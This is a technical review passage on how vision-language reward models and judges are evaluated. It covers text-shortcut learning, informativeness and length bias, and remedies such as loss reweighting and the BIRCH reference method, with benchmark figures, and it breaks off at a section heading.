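So judges can do badly on long answers even when nobody has filtered the pairs for difficulty. Style may distract judges from truth, which would explain why they do worse on long answers than on short ones, since two short answers barely differ in style. But the gap may have other causes. A long answer contains more claims to check, and annotators counted a major omission as an error, so a judge that favoured detail was sometimes right. In 25% of cases, the three annotators did not all agree on whether an answer was correct, so the labels are not fully reliable.

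Scores have since risen. The best overall score in February 2025 was 72%, and *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports 82.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On general correctness, the 8B version of the probe from Li, Fan and colleagues scored 73.5%, ten percentage points above Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Scorers with similar overall scores can differ in how well they detect hallucinations. Li, Fan and colleagues trained one probe on edits that CLIP, an older model for matching images with text, could detect, and another on edits that it mostly could not. The probes scored 60.3% and 59.7%, respectively, on the five areas of Multimodal RewardBench used for comparison, but 78.4% and 72.0% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs.

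### Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers models that can produce images as well as text. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: creating an image from text, editing an image, writing text with images in it, and reasoning about images. The strongest judge tested, Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 74.4% and 79.5% on the four tasks. GPT-5 averaged 72.2% and GPT-4o 59.7%.

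Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compare these scores with a human score of more than 90%. That figure is the rate at which annotators agreed with one another after the team removed the pairs with the most disagreement. It shows that the labels are reliable, but it probably overstates how well a new person would do on the test.

For the three generation tasks, nine judges assessed each pair, and the team dropped a pair if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. This filter removes easy pairs, but it also removes pairs that nearly every judge gets wrong, which are the kind VL-RewardBench collects. It could therefore hide a strong bias if the judges share one.

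The reasoning task did not use that filter. It is also the most relevant task to visual correctness, because the judge assesses answers to questions about given images. Some answers include images of their own, such as sketches a model made while working on the problem. GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time when the better answer contained an image and the worse one was only text, but 38.9% of the time when the better answer was only text and the worse one contained an image. Gemini 3 Pro showed the same preference, with a gap of 17.9 points. Judges seem to favour answers with images much as they favour captions with extra detail, whether or not the image supports the right conclusion.

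Open models had particular trouble with questions from V*, a test of visual search. The best of the six open models listed in the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) scored 51.1% on these questions, though there were only 37 pairs. Taking nine votes instead of one again helped little, raising the GPT and Gemini judges' scores by about one point and the Qwen3-VL judges' scores not at all.

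In March 2026, *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) introduced a trained judge that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. It averaged 77.0% over the four tasks, against 76.3% for the much larger Gemini 3 Pro. The judge has to describe the images, list the claims in each answer and check the claims against its descriptions before it gives a score. Prompting the untrained model to follow these steps raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning.

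### Why a correct choice does not show that a judge looked

Kumar and colleagues use the term "visual grounding failure" for a judge that does better than chance while ignoring the images. None of these benchmark scores can rule out this failure, because the true answer is often also the better written one.

In one example pair from Multimodal RewardBench, the picture shows a traffic light, and the question is how many directions a car stopped there could take when the light turns green. The chosen answer lists three (straight ahead, left and right) and cites a sign with a three-way arrow between the two red signals. The rejected answer is a single sentence that gives the number as two, without a reason.

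A judge that had never seen the picture would probably still pick the correct answer and score the point, because that answer is more specific and cites evidence. If the sign had allowed only two directions, the judge would presumably have made the same choice and been wrong, but the benchmark contains no such pair to test for this.

One part of Multimodal RewardBench tests for social bias with 508 pairs in which the image is irrelevant by design. The pairs are built on questions such as whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the correct answer is that this is unclear. A scorer can get every pair right by always choosing "unclear." Li, Fan and colleagues found that scores on these pairs can be arbitrary. Their 2B probe got 99.8% and their 8B probe 18.7%, although both used the same training recipe. They attribute the difference to answer length, since the 2B probe tended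 to give longer answers lower scores and the 8B probe tended to give them higher ones.

VL-RewardBench is better protected against this shortcut because its true and false answers are the same length on average. Other clues in the wording may remain. For example, an error inserted into a finished description can read slightly out of place, and a scorer trained on edited captions could learn to detect that without using the picture.

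The difficulty filter might also introduce an unintended clue to the right answer. If the four small models all favoured a confident style, the filter would have removed most pairs in which the confident answer was true. The less confident answer would then usually be the true one in the remaining pairs, and a scorer would do well simply by favouring less confident answers.

Progress on these benchmarks is hard to interpret for the same reason. *MSRL*'s training method, which begins with comparisons of text answers, raised a judge's average on VL-RewardBench from 66.6% to 75.9% without additional labelled comparisons of answers about images. The judge may have become better at reasoning about images, or only at recognising a well-argued answer. To find out, researchers have to remove the image and see whether accuracy falls, or change it so that the other answer becomes true and see whether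 the judge switches.

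## Reward models trained with the images removed

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs of answers about images, some with the images and some without. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the text-only models were almost as accurate as the ones trained with images. On pairs from other datasets, even the models trained with images did much worse, and they tended to get the same pairs wrong as the text-only models.

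### Accuracy on familiar data

The experiment used three of the datasets behind VL-RewardBench. VLFeedback has 79,258 training questions, each with four answers rated by GPT-4V. POVID, which uses injected errors, has 16,336 questions. RLHF-V has 5,265 questions, and the preferred answer to each is a person's correction of the rejected one.

Li, Wen and colleagues built each reward model from InternVL2-8B, a VLM with 8 billion parameters. They froze the image encoder and trained the rest for one pass through the data. None of the test images appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the preferred answer got the higher score.

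| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

A model with no access to images at any stage scored within two points of the standard model on every dataset. On RLHF-V, which has 400 test questions, the difference was about six pairs. Removing the images at test time lowered the standard model's score by 2.8 points on average and by 4.6 on VLFeedback, so it made only limited use of them.

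A reward model can legitimately achieve high accuracy without the image, because some answers are incoherent or don't address the question and can be rejected from the text alone. But the text-only model may also have learned quirks of one dataset, in which case its accuracy should fall sharply on another.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

It did collapse, and the standard models, which had the images throughout, also did badly:

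| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The standard models averaged 91.4% on familiar data and 68.1% on unfamiliar data. The POVID model was perfect on its own test set but did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. Dataset size does not explain the differences. When Li, Wen and colleagues cut VLFeedback to 3,000 questions, the model trained on it still scored 90.3% on POVID and 67.3% on RLHF-V.

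To test whether text cues were responsible, they split the unfamiliar test pairs into those each text-only model got right and those it got wrong. The standard model trained on the same dataset was, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. The gap ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points.

This is good evidence that the two models rely on similar cues, but the figure probably overstates the problem. Some pairs are hard for any scorer, which would produce a gap even without shortcuts. The analysis also assumes that all three datasets use the same standard for a good answer. GPT-4V and the people who corrected answers for RLHF-V may have applied somewhat different standards, and a reward model can't satisfy both.

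One cue is answer length. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A model that learned from POVID to favour short answers would be wrong on about two thirds of the RLHF-V pairs. But length is only part of the explanation, because the text-only models lost little accuracy when Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets.

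A subtler cue in POVID is that the process used to inject errors often adds description the question did not ask for, so a model can learn to reject whichever answer contains it. In one example, slightly rewording the two answers made both the standard model and the text-only model prefer the wrong one.

Li, Fan and colleagues produced a more extreme case by training the kind of probe described earlier to score human-written captions above a VLM's captions for the same images. The two sets differ in authorship, length and style as well as accuracy, and the probe evidently learned differences other than accuracy. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and selected the more hallucinated captions in every best-of-N test.

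### How a text cue displaces the visual check

The Bradley-Terry loss falls whenever the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's, whatever the reason. In a hypothetical set of 100 caption pairs, the rejected caption usually ends with a remark about the mood of the scene. Picking the caption without that remark gives the right answer in 80 pairs and the wrong one in 20.

Before training, the scores are equal and the average loss is 0.69. A reward model that uses only the cue gets its lowest average loss by scoring the caption without the remark 1.39 points higher, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8. The loss is then 0.22 on each of the 80 pairs where the cue is right and 1.61 on each of the 20 where it is wrong, or 0.50 on average.

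Now suppose that the model also has a rough visual check, which is right 70% of the time whether or not the cue is. The check and the cue disagree on 38 pairs. The cue is right in 24 of these and the check in 14, so the best combination of the two follows the cue whenever they disagree. Adding the check makes the model more confident when the two agree and less confident when they don't. This lowers the average loss from 0.50 to 0.45 but changes none of the model's choices, so accuracy stays at 80%.

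The 20 exceptions account for almost two thirds of the loss that remains after the model learns the cue. A perfect visual check would remove nearly all of that remaining loss, but the model has to start with a rough check, and it can also reduce the loss by finding more text cues. In the real datasets, text alone predicted 85% to 99.5% of the labels, so the image had even less room to improve predictions than in this example.

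Li, Wen and colleagues also argue that text cues are easier to learn because an image contains far more detail than a short answer. If so, making the detail easier to use should help. They divided each image into more sub-images for the encoder, and accuracy on unfamiliar data generally improved for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V. However, going from 6 sub-images to 12 barely reduced the dependence on text cues. Larger models did better overall, but the 2B, 4B and 8B versions all did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V.

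### Weighting pairs by whether text can solve them

The proposed remedy trains two reward models side by side and uses the failures of one to decide what the other should learn from:

1. Make two identical copies of the starting model.
2. Train one copy, the text-only twin, on the pairs without their images.
3. Train the other copy, the main model, on the same pairs with their images.
4. Compute both models' losses on each pair, and give the pair more weight in the main model's training if the twin's loss is relatively high.
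5. Discard the twin after training.

The weight, which Li, Wen and colleagues call the shortcut-failure coefficient, is

weight = L_text / (L_text + L_image)

L_text is the twin's Bradley-Terry loss on the pair, and L_image is the main model's. The main model minimises the average of weight × L_image. The algorithm treats the weight as a fixed number at each step, so the main model can't lower its loss by changing this weight.

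In the invented example, suppose the twin has learned the cue while the main model still gives both answers in every pair equal odds, for a loss of 0.69. Each of the 80 ordinary pairs gets a weight of 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.69), or about 0.24, and each of the 20 exceptions gets about 0.70. The exceptions' share of the total weight rises from 20% to 42%. The cue is now right for 58% of the weighted data, while the visual check is still right for 70%. Where the two disagree, the 14 pairs that the check gets right have a total weight of 9.8, compared with 5.8 for the 24 it gets wrong, so the main model does better by relying on the check.

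The formula depends on the ratio of the two losses, so if the main model learns the cue as quickly as the twin does, every pair gets a weight of one half and the weighting has no effect. The method works only if having the image lets the main model diverge from the twin. The weights then reinforce the difference by favouring pairs on which the main model does better than the twin.

Li, Wen and colleagues also work out the weight when both models fit the data as well as possible. It is approximately 1 / (2 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the twin's remaining uncertainty that the image would remove. The weight therefore ranges from one half, for a pair where the image adds nothing, to 1, for a pair that the image settles completely. So the strongest shift away from text cues has to happen earlier in training, while the main model still does worse than the twin on the easy pairs.

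Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller models gained less on unfamiliar data, with increases of 6.4 points for the 2B version and 6.8 for the 4B version. The gap between pairs the text-only model got right and pairs it got wrong narrowed in all six transfers between datasets. Using the finished reward model takes no more compute than before, though training requires running a second model of the same size.

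### Choosing among 64 answers

To see whether the reweighted models were more useful, Li, Wen and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question and let a reward model choose one. GPT-4o graded the chosen answers on LLaVA-Bench, MM-Vet and MMHal-V. MM-Vet covers a range of visual skills, and MMHal-V is a version of MMHal-Bench that shows the grader the image.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
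|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting improved every score. In two cases, RLHF-V on MM-Vet and POVID on LLaVA-Bench, selecting answers with the standard reward model had given clearly worse results than no selection, and reweighting fixed this. The evidence on hallucination is weaker. Two of the three gains on MMHal-V, 0.04 and 0.06, are too small to mean much on such a small benchmark. Only the POVID model, which had the strongest text shortcut, improved substantially on it.

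### RoVRM, which adds text comparisons on purpose

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *RoVRM*, went in what looks like the opposite direction. They reasoned that many human preferences apply with or without an image, so text comparisons could make up for the shortage of image comparisons. They trained a reward model, starting from LLaVA-1.5-7B, in three phases:

1. **Text only.** The model learns from about 20,000 comparisons selected from UltraFeedback, a large collection of preferences about text answers.
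2. **Captions in place of images.** It learns from about 10,000 comparisons of answers about images, with a caption substituted for each image. In the paper's illustration, the caption mentions four mangosteens, and the rejected answer guesses that the fruit is a pitaya.
3. **Images.** It learns from the RLAIF-V comparisons, about 83,000 in all, with the images restored.

To select data for the first two phases, Wang, Gan and colleagues calculated how each comparison would change the model's parameters. They kept the comparisons whose effect was closest to that of the next phase's data. Using 40,000 text comparisons gave worse results than using 20,000.

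They compared RoVRM with a reward model trained only on the image comparisons. Each chose among eight answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Reward model | AMBER Hal (%) | AMBER Cover (%) | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination (%) | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 37.1 | 50.3 | 55.0 | 66.7 |
| Image comparisons only | 29.0 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 73.6 |
| RoVRM | 23.9 | 53.2 | 40.6 | 82.0 |

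Cover rose too, so the lower Hal did not come from naming fewer objects. When the policy was instead trained by reinforcement learning, RoVRM again gave a lower Hal than the other reward model (23.4% against 29.1%), but also a slightly lower Cover. Human evaluators preferred the answers selected by RoVRM on LLaVA-Bench by 27 to 12, with 21 ties.

The text phase accounted for much of the improvement. Without it, the LLaVA-Bench score for best-of-eight selection fell from 82.0 to 71.3, and Hal rose from 23.9% to 26.7%. But text comparisons could not entirely replace image comparisons. RoVRM roughly matched the ordinary reward model trained on 83,000 image comparisons when it was given 5,000, but its results were worse when it was given none, especially in reinforcement learning.

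### How both results can hold

The text cues that hurt the reward models in *The Devil Is in the Details* came from the image datasets. In POVID, an unrequested description signals a rejected answer because of how the dataset's creators made the rejected answers. There is no reason to expect that cue in UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback can teach a reward model to prefer answers that are coherent and address the question, which is useful with or without an image. RoVRM still has to learn from images in its last phase.

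If this explanation is right, text comparisons should help more with general quality than with hallucination, and later experiments mostly agree. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, trained reward models on one dataset at a time. Four trained only on text comparisons chose the correct short answer in 83% to 86% of Multimodal RewardBench's visual question answering pairs, compared with 79.5% for a model trained on RLAIF-V. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, however, they scored only 58% to 63%, against 92.4% for the RLAIF-V model. (The second comparison is less reliable, partly because VL-RewardBench shares pairs with RLAIF-V and partly because the paper's table repeats a column for the text-only models.)

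*MSRL*, the successor to RoVRM, shows a similar pattern. Adding the text stage raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench's general pairs from 62.7% to 75.4%, but only from 73.4% to 78.2% on its hallucination pairs.

A reward model can also learn its preferences from text and still use the image. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, merged the parameters of a text-only reward model and a VLM without further training. The text-only model scored 31.4% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, and the best merged model scored 61.7%. Its overall score fell from 59.7% to 44.5% when the researchers removed the images.

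The main RoVRM experiments include no such test, so they don't show whether text-first training makes a reward model use the image more or less. A model that has already learned what a good answer reads like might learn mainly about visual errors from the image comparisons. Or it might get most of those comparisons right from the text from the start, which would leave little loss to train it to check the image, as in the invented example.

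RoVRM's caption phase carries a similar risk. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) tested a related shortcut by training a policy, not a reward model, with captions that contained the answers. The policy earned nearly full reward, but its score with the image alone rose by only 0.120, compared with 0.323 for a policy trained without captions. RoVRM may avoid this problem because it drops the captions before its final phase, whereas that policy had them throughout training.

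Li, Wen and colleagues did not report how accurate their reweighted reward models were with the images removed, so some of the gain on unfamiliar data could come from replacing narrow text cues with more general ones. They also used the models only to choose among finished answers, not to train a policy. This is a weaker test, because a policy in training can move toward any cue that still raises the score, while choosing among 64 answers can favour a cue only if one of them already contains it.

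## Judges that choose the more informative wrong answer

The trained reward models learned misleading cues from particular datasets. A general VLM prompted to act as a judge has not learned from those comparisons, so it should not share their quirks, but it can have a preference of its own. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found that judges tend to choose the more informative answer, even when the image contradicts it. They named this informativeness bias.

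One example is a photograph of a park bench, with a question about the name of the park. Answer A is that the image does not show the name, which is true. Answer B is a specific name, supposedly inscribed on the bench. The judge chose Answer B, but when the same model was asked the question directly, it replied that the name could not be determined from the picture.

### Accuracy with and without the image

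Many of the experiments use the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), built from 4,414 image-and-instruction pairs in 14 datasets. The tasks include captioning, maths, charts and reading text. Six VLMs wrote the answers, and six of the paper's authors compared them, with instructions to disregard length.

The 2024 results already contained a hint that judges could manage without the image. On a sample of pairs without ties, GPT-4V matched the human choice 86.8% of the time with no image and 87.8% of the time with a detailed written description instead. (It returned fewer verdicts without the description, so the two figures do not cover exactly the same pairs.)

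Zou and colleagues tested this systematically on 7,756 pairs from the benchmark and on VL-RewardBench. They define a judge's image reliance score as

image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image (%) | Without image (%) | Image reliance score | Image reliance score on VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
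| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | −0.1 | 1.9 |

The image added less than 3 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and less than 5 on VL-RewardBench. Such small gains raise the question of what judges use instead of the image, though they don't prove that judges ignore it, since the wording alone may be enough to identify the better answer in many pairs.

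### Sorting pairs by informativeness

A judge's standard criteria are accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. Zou and colleagues dropped accuracy and had GPT-4o use the other four to decide which answer in each pair was more informative. They showed GPT-4o the question and both answers but not the image, and told it to ignore correctness and never declare a tie. People who followed the same rubric on 100 pairs from each benchmark agreed with GPT-4o on 91% and 94% of them.

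These labels divide the benchmark in two. In an aligned pair, people preferred the more informative answer. In a conflicting pair, they preferred the less informative one. Then

informativeness bias = accuracy on aligned pairs − accuracy on conflicting pairs

A judge that is equally accurate on aligned and conflicting pairs has a bias of zero. GPT-4o scored 85.3% on aligned pairs and 26.3% on conflicting pairs, for a bias of 59.0 points. The bias was 52.9 points for Llama 3.2 90B and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model, had a bias of only 29.5 points, but it was less accurate overall.

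One reason for caution about these numbers is that GPT-4o sorted the pairs it was then tested on. "Helpfulness" is close to a general verdict on quality, so the sorting may partly reflect GPT-4o's own preferences. That can't be the whole explanation, because people mostly agreed with the sorting and LLaVA-1.6-34B had a slightly larger bias (60.2).

Second, people may reject an informative answer that contains no false statement. In one example, the question is what is inside a balloon a boy is holding. The rejected answer describes the balloon's shape, shine and lightness at length but never mentions what fills it. A judge that prefers this answer mistakenly rewards a failure to answer the question rather than a visual hallucination.

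### How an average hides the bias

Conflicting pairs make up 32% of MLLM-as-a-Judge, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy comes mainly from the aligned ones:

0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 ≈ 66%

With equal numbers of each, it would be

0.50 × 85.3 + 0.50 × 26.3 ≈ 56%

When Zou and colleagues balanced the benchmark by discarding aligned pairs, the judges' accuracy did fall to around 55%.

The trivial rule of always choosing the answer labelled more informative would score about 68% on the benchmark. That is slightly better than GPT-4o, at 66%, and about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight judges at 67.6%.

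GPT-4o came close to always choosing the more informative answer. It chose that answer in 85.3% of aligned pairs, where people preferred it, and in 73.7% of conflicting pairs, where people rejected it. GPT-4o was therefore right in only 26.3% of conflicting pairs. The rates at which it chose the more informative answer differed by less than 12 points between the two types of pairs.

The mix could also shift while a policy trains on such verdicts. If the policy learns to add detail without checking it, more of its informative answers will be wrong, and the judge will become less accurate as training comes to depend on it.

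Newer judges have a related problem that their average accuracy hides. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 judges assess single answers to questions about images, first without and then with a short justification written by GPT-5.4 mini. With the justification, the judges rejected 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%. But it also made them less likely to reject correct answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

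GPT-5.4 followed the pattern, rejecting 35.4% of wrong answers without a justification and 27.1% of those with one. Two judges instead rejected more wrong answers when they came with a justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%.

### Informativeness and length

More informative answers are usually longer, and length alone can sway a judge. When Chen, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 lengthen answers without changing their intent, GPT-4V scored them 0.6 points higher on average and Gemini 0.75 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 5. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, found that making the same answer wordier swayed five VLM judges more than swapping the order of the answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), which covers text-only judges, attributes one such error to the extra information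 in a long answer.

Zou and colleagues measured length bias as a judge's accuracy when people preferred the longer answer minus its accuracy when they preferred the shorter one. For GPT-4o it was 32.9 points, a little over half its informativeness bias. To try to remove the effect of length, they had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and extra words, under strict instructions to add no information. They kept only pairs whose lengths were then within five words of each other. The table gives informativeness bias before and after these steps.

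| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge | Equal lengths | VL-RewardBench | Equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 52.9 | 40.2 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 42.3 |

Padding the shorter answer reduces the bias, but most of it remains. Judges might reject the padded answer because it is tedious, which would make the remaining bias look larger than it is. This effect is probably small for GPT-4o, which was nearly neutral toward padded answers in the text-only tests of *Judging the Judges* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama model favoured padded answers in those tests. If they also do so with images, padding would have helped the shorter answer, and the table would understate their remaining bias.

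A different check by Cai and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Generic text that resembled an explanation but contained nothing specific to the question made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer. A justification seems to need relevant content to persuade judges.

Zou and colleagues go further and describe informativeness bias as the root cause of length bias, but their experiment does not establish this. A large bias remains when the answers do not differ in length. However, answers that were merely lengthened also received higher scores, which suggests that length has a separate effect.

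Unsupported additions do not always make a judge prefer a caption. In *NOBODY Was There*, Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026) studied captions that mention people who are not in the picture, such as a diner at an empty table. They asked people and eight VLM judges to choose between a caption written by a person and one of similar length written by a VLM. When only the VLM's caption mentioned an absent person, the odds that the VLM judges chose it were 0.13 times what they were when neither caption did. For human judges the figure was 0.48, so the models penalised the error more heavily than people did. Because the captions were of similar length, mentioning an absent person may have replaced other detail instead of adding to it.

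### Whether the conflicting pairs are harder to see

Judges might have low accuracy on conflicting pairs because the right answer depends on fine print or small objects they can't make out, rather than because they prefer more informative answers.

Difficulty alone would not explain GPT-4o's score of 26.3%, though, because a judge that could not see the relevant detail and guessed at random would score 50%. A stronger version of the objection is that the judge picks the more informative answer only when it can't see the detail. That would be a sensible guess on a benchmark where the more informative answer is right 68% of the time, and it would also produce a score well below 50% on conflicting pairs.

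The best way to tell these apart is to ask the judge the question directly. Zou and colleagues report that judges often answer correctly and then choose the wrong answer anyway. In one example, GPT-4o was asked what is written at the top of the left page of an open book, and it gave the correct title. As a judge, it rejected that title in favour of a long answer that placed the title on the right-hand page, and it repeated the mistake in its explanation. The paper gives several such cases but does not report how frequent they are.

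Cai and colleagues tested a similar situation with 70 easy questions, which their judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time on average. They paired each question with a deliberately wrong answer. The judges rejected 84% of these answers when they were presented alone and 77% when they came with a persuasive argument. So text can mislead a judge about something it can see. But this 7-point drop is smaller than the 12.5-point drop on the main, harder set of questions, which suggests that poor vision makes the problem worse.

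The image also helps every judge more on conflicting pairs than on aligned ones, on both benchmarks. If judges could not see the decisive details, the image should help very little on conflicting pairs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because judges already get most aligned pairs right without the image, so they have less room to improve on them.

Difficulty is a much better explanation for some other results. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) paired a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: X", with a long and incorrect chain of reasoning. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 4.4% of the time, GPT-5 in its thinking mode 20.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 23.3%. These pairs came from questions on which all the models that wrote the answers had failed to reason correctly, so the judges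 may well have believed the wrong answer. An old 7B version of LLaVA, which did little better than guessing on most of the benchmark, had the highest score, at 35.5%.

When both answers in the same benchmark included reasoning, models differed in whether they favoured the longer one. GPT-5 in thinking mode was right 72.0% of the time when the longer answer was correct and 47.4% when the shorter one was. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the figures were 40.3% and 76.9%.

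Difficulty therefore probably explains part of GPT-4o's poor score on conflicting pairs, but not all of it. The same model did much better on them after a change in procedure that gave it no new information about the image. (How often a judge fails to see an error, and how often it sees the error and disregards it, is a separate question.)

### Why a judge's own answer is a poor reference

One possible remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and then compare both candidates with its own answer. This lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 66.5% to 65.1%, although it worked for the park bench, because the judge answered that no name was visible.

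A short reference leaves out many true details, which the judge then treats as unsupported. In one example, the question was what the red street signs in a photograph mean. GPT-4o's own answer was that they are "No Entry" signs. One candidate gave the same meaning and correctly added that the signs stand at the beginning of the street. GPT-4o judged that addition speculative and chose the shorter candidate, although people had preferred the longer one. Captions pose the same risk for the reward model in LLaVA-RLHF.

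With its own answer as a reference, GPT-4o gained 5.5 points on conflicting pairs and lost 4.6 on aligned ones. Since aligned pairs are about twice as common, the loss outweighed the gain:

0.32 × 5.5 − 0.68 × 4.6 ≈ −1.4

Informativeness bias nevertheless fell by 10.1 points. A lower bias alone does not show that a judge has improved, because a judge that chose at random would have no bias. The plain reference mainly made GPT-4o less likely to choose informative answers, whether they were right or wrong. It did help some other judges, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro from 67.6% to 69.2%.

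### BIRCH, a reference built from both answers

Zou and colleagues designed BIRCH (Balanced Informativeness and Correctness with a Truthful Anchor) to give the judge a reference that is accurate but as detailed as the candidates:

1. **Correct.** The judge checks each answer against the image, fixes errors, removes claims that the image can't support and notes why. In one example it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model cannot be confirmed.
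2. **Merge.** It combines the two corrected answers into one reference.
3. **Compare.** It looks at the image again and compares each original answer with the reference.

The reference should keep any true detail from either answer, so the judge has no reason to penalise it. It should also correct any false detail, so the judge can compare two texts instead of checking the answer against the image. *RevisEval* (2024) had used a similar idea for text-only judges, revising an answer and then scoring the original against the revision.

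| GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge | Overall (%) | Aligned pairs (%) | Conflicting pairs (%) | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard judging | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 |

BIRCH improved accuracy on both kinds of pair, which the plain reference could not do. On a balanced benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy would rise from 56% to about 68%. This gain reflects a better ability to tell good answers from bad ones, not just a weaker preference for detail. On conflicting pairs, however, GPT-4o still scored below 50%, while Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 50.7% and 52.0%.

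All eight judges improved overall on both benchmarks, though weaker models gained less, presumably because models with poor visual perception also make poor corrections. LLaVA-1.5-13B went from 56.2% to 59.5% on MLLM-as-a-Judge. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o rose from 61.1% to 67.0%.

Zou and colleagues found many mistakes in the human labels of both benchmarks and corrected them by hand before testing, so these results depend on their revisions. One label, for example, favoured an answer that described a single track in the snow when there were several. The corrections were probably needed, but Zou and colleagues do not report how many labels changed or whether the people who changed them knew which answer the judges had chosen.

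BIRCH takes about twice as long to run because it adds a pass in which the judge corrects and merges the answers. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the time per pair rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds. Changing the judge's instructions takes less computation, but the results are less predictable. When Cai and colleagues told judges to decide conservatively, Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers with persuasive arguments rose by 22.7 points, while InternVL3.5-8B's fell by 1.0 point.

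BIRCH can fail either when GPT-4o writes the reference or when it uses the reference to choose an answer. One question is how many likes a TikTok star's content had received. The chart shows 5,200 million, but the wrong answer gives 5.2 million and explains where the number appears in the chart. GPT-4o copied 5.2 million into the reference and then chose the wrong answer because it matched. In the balloon example, the reference correctly stated that the balloon was filled with gas, probably helium. GPT-4o still chose the long description that never answered the question, on the grounds that it was more detailed.

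## Judges that see the error and still reward it

Zou and colleagues described judges that answered a question about an image correctly and then preferred a wrong answer, but did not report how often this happened. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) counted such cases for two 7-billion-parameter judges in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judges made this mistake on 16.4% and 14.1% of the test pairs, somewhat more often than they erred after misreading the image.

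One example question is how many more Nobel Prize winners a table lists for Canada than for Italy in the 1990s. The table gives 8 for Canada and 1 for Italy, so the difference is 7. The answer being judged gives 7 and 3, with a difference of 4, and its human score was 1 out of 5. A judge called Flex-Judge wrote out the correct counts and difference, but still called the answer accurate and gave it 5 out of 5.

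### Misreading and anchoring

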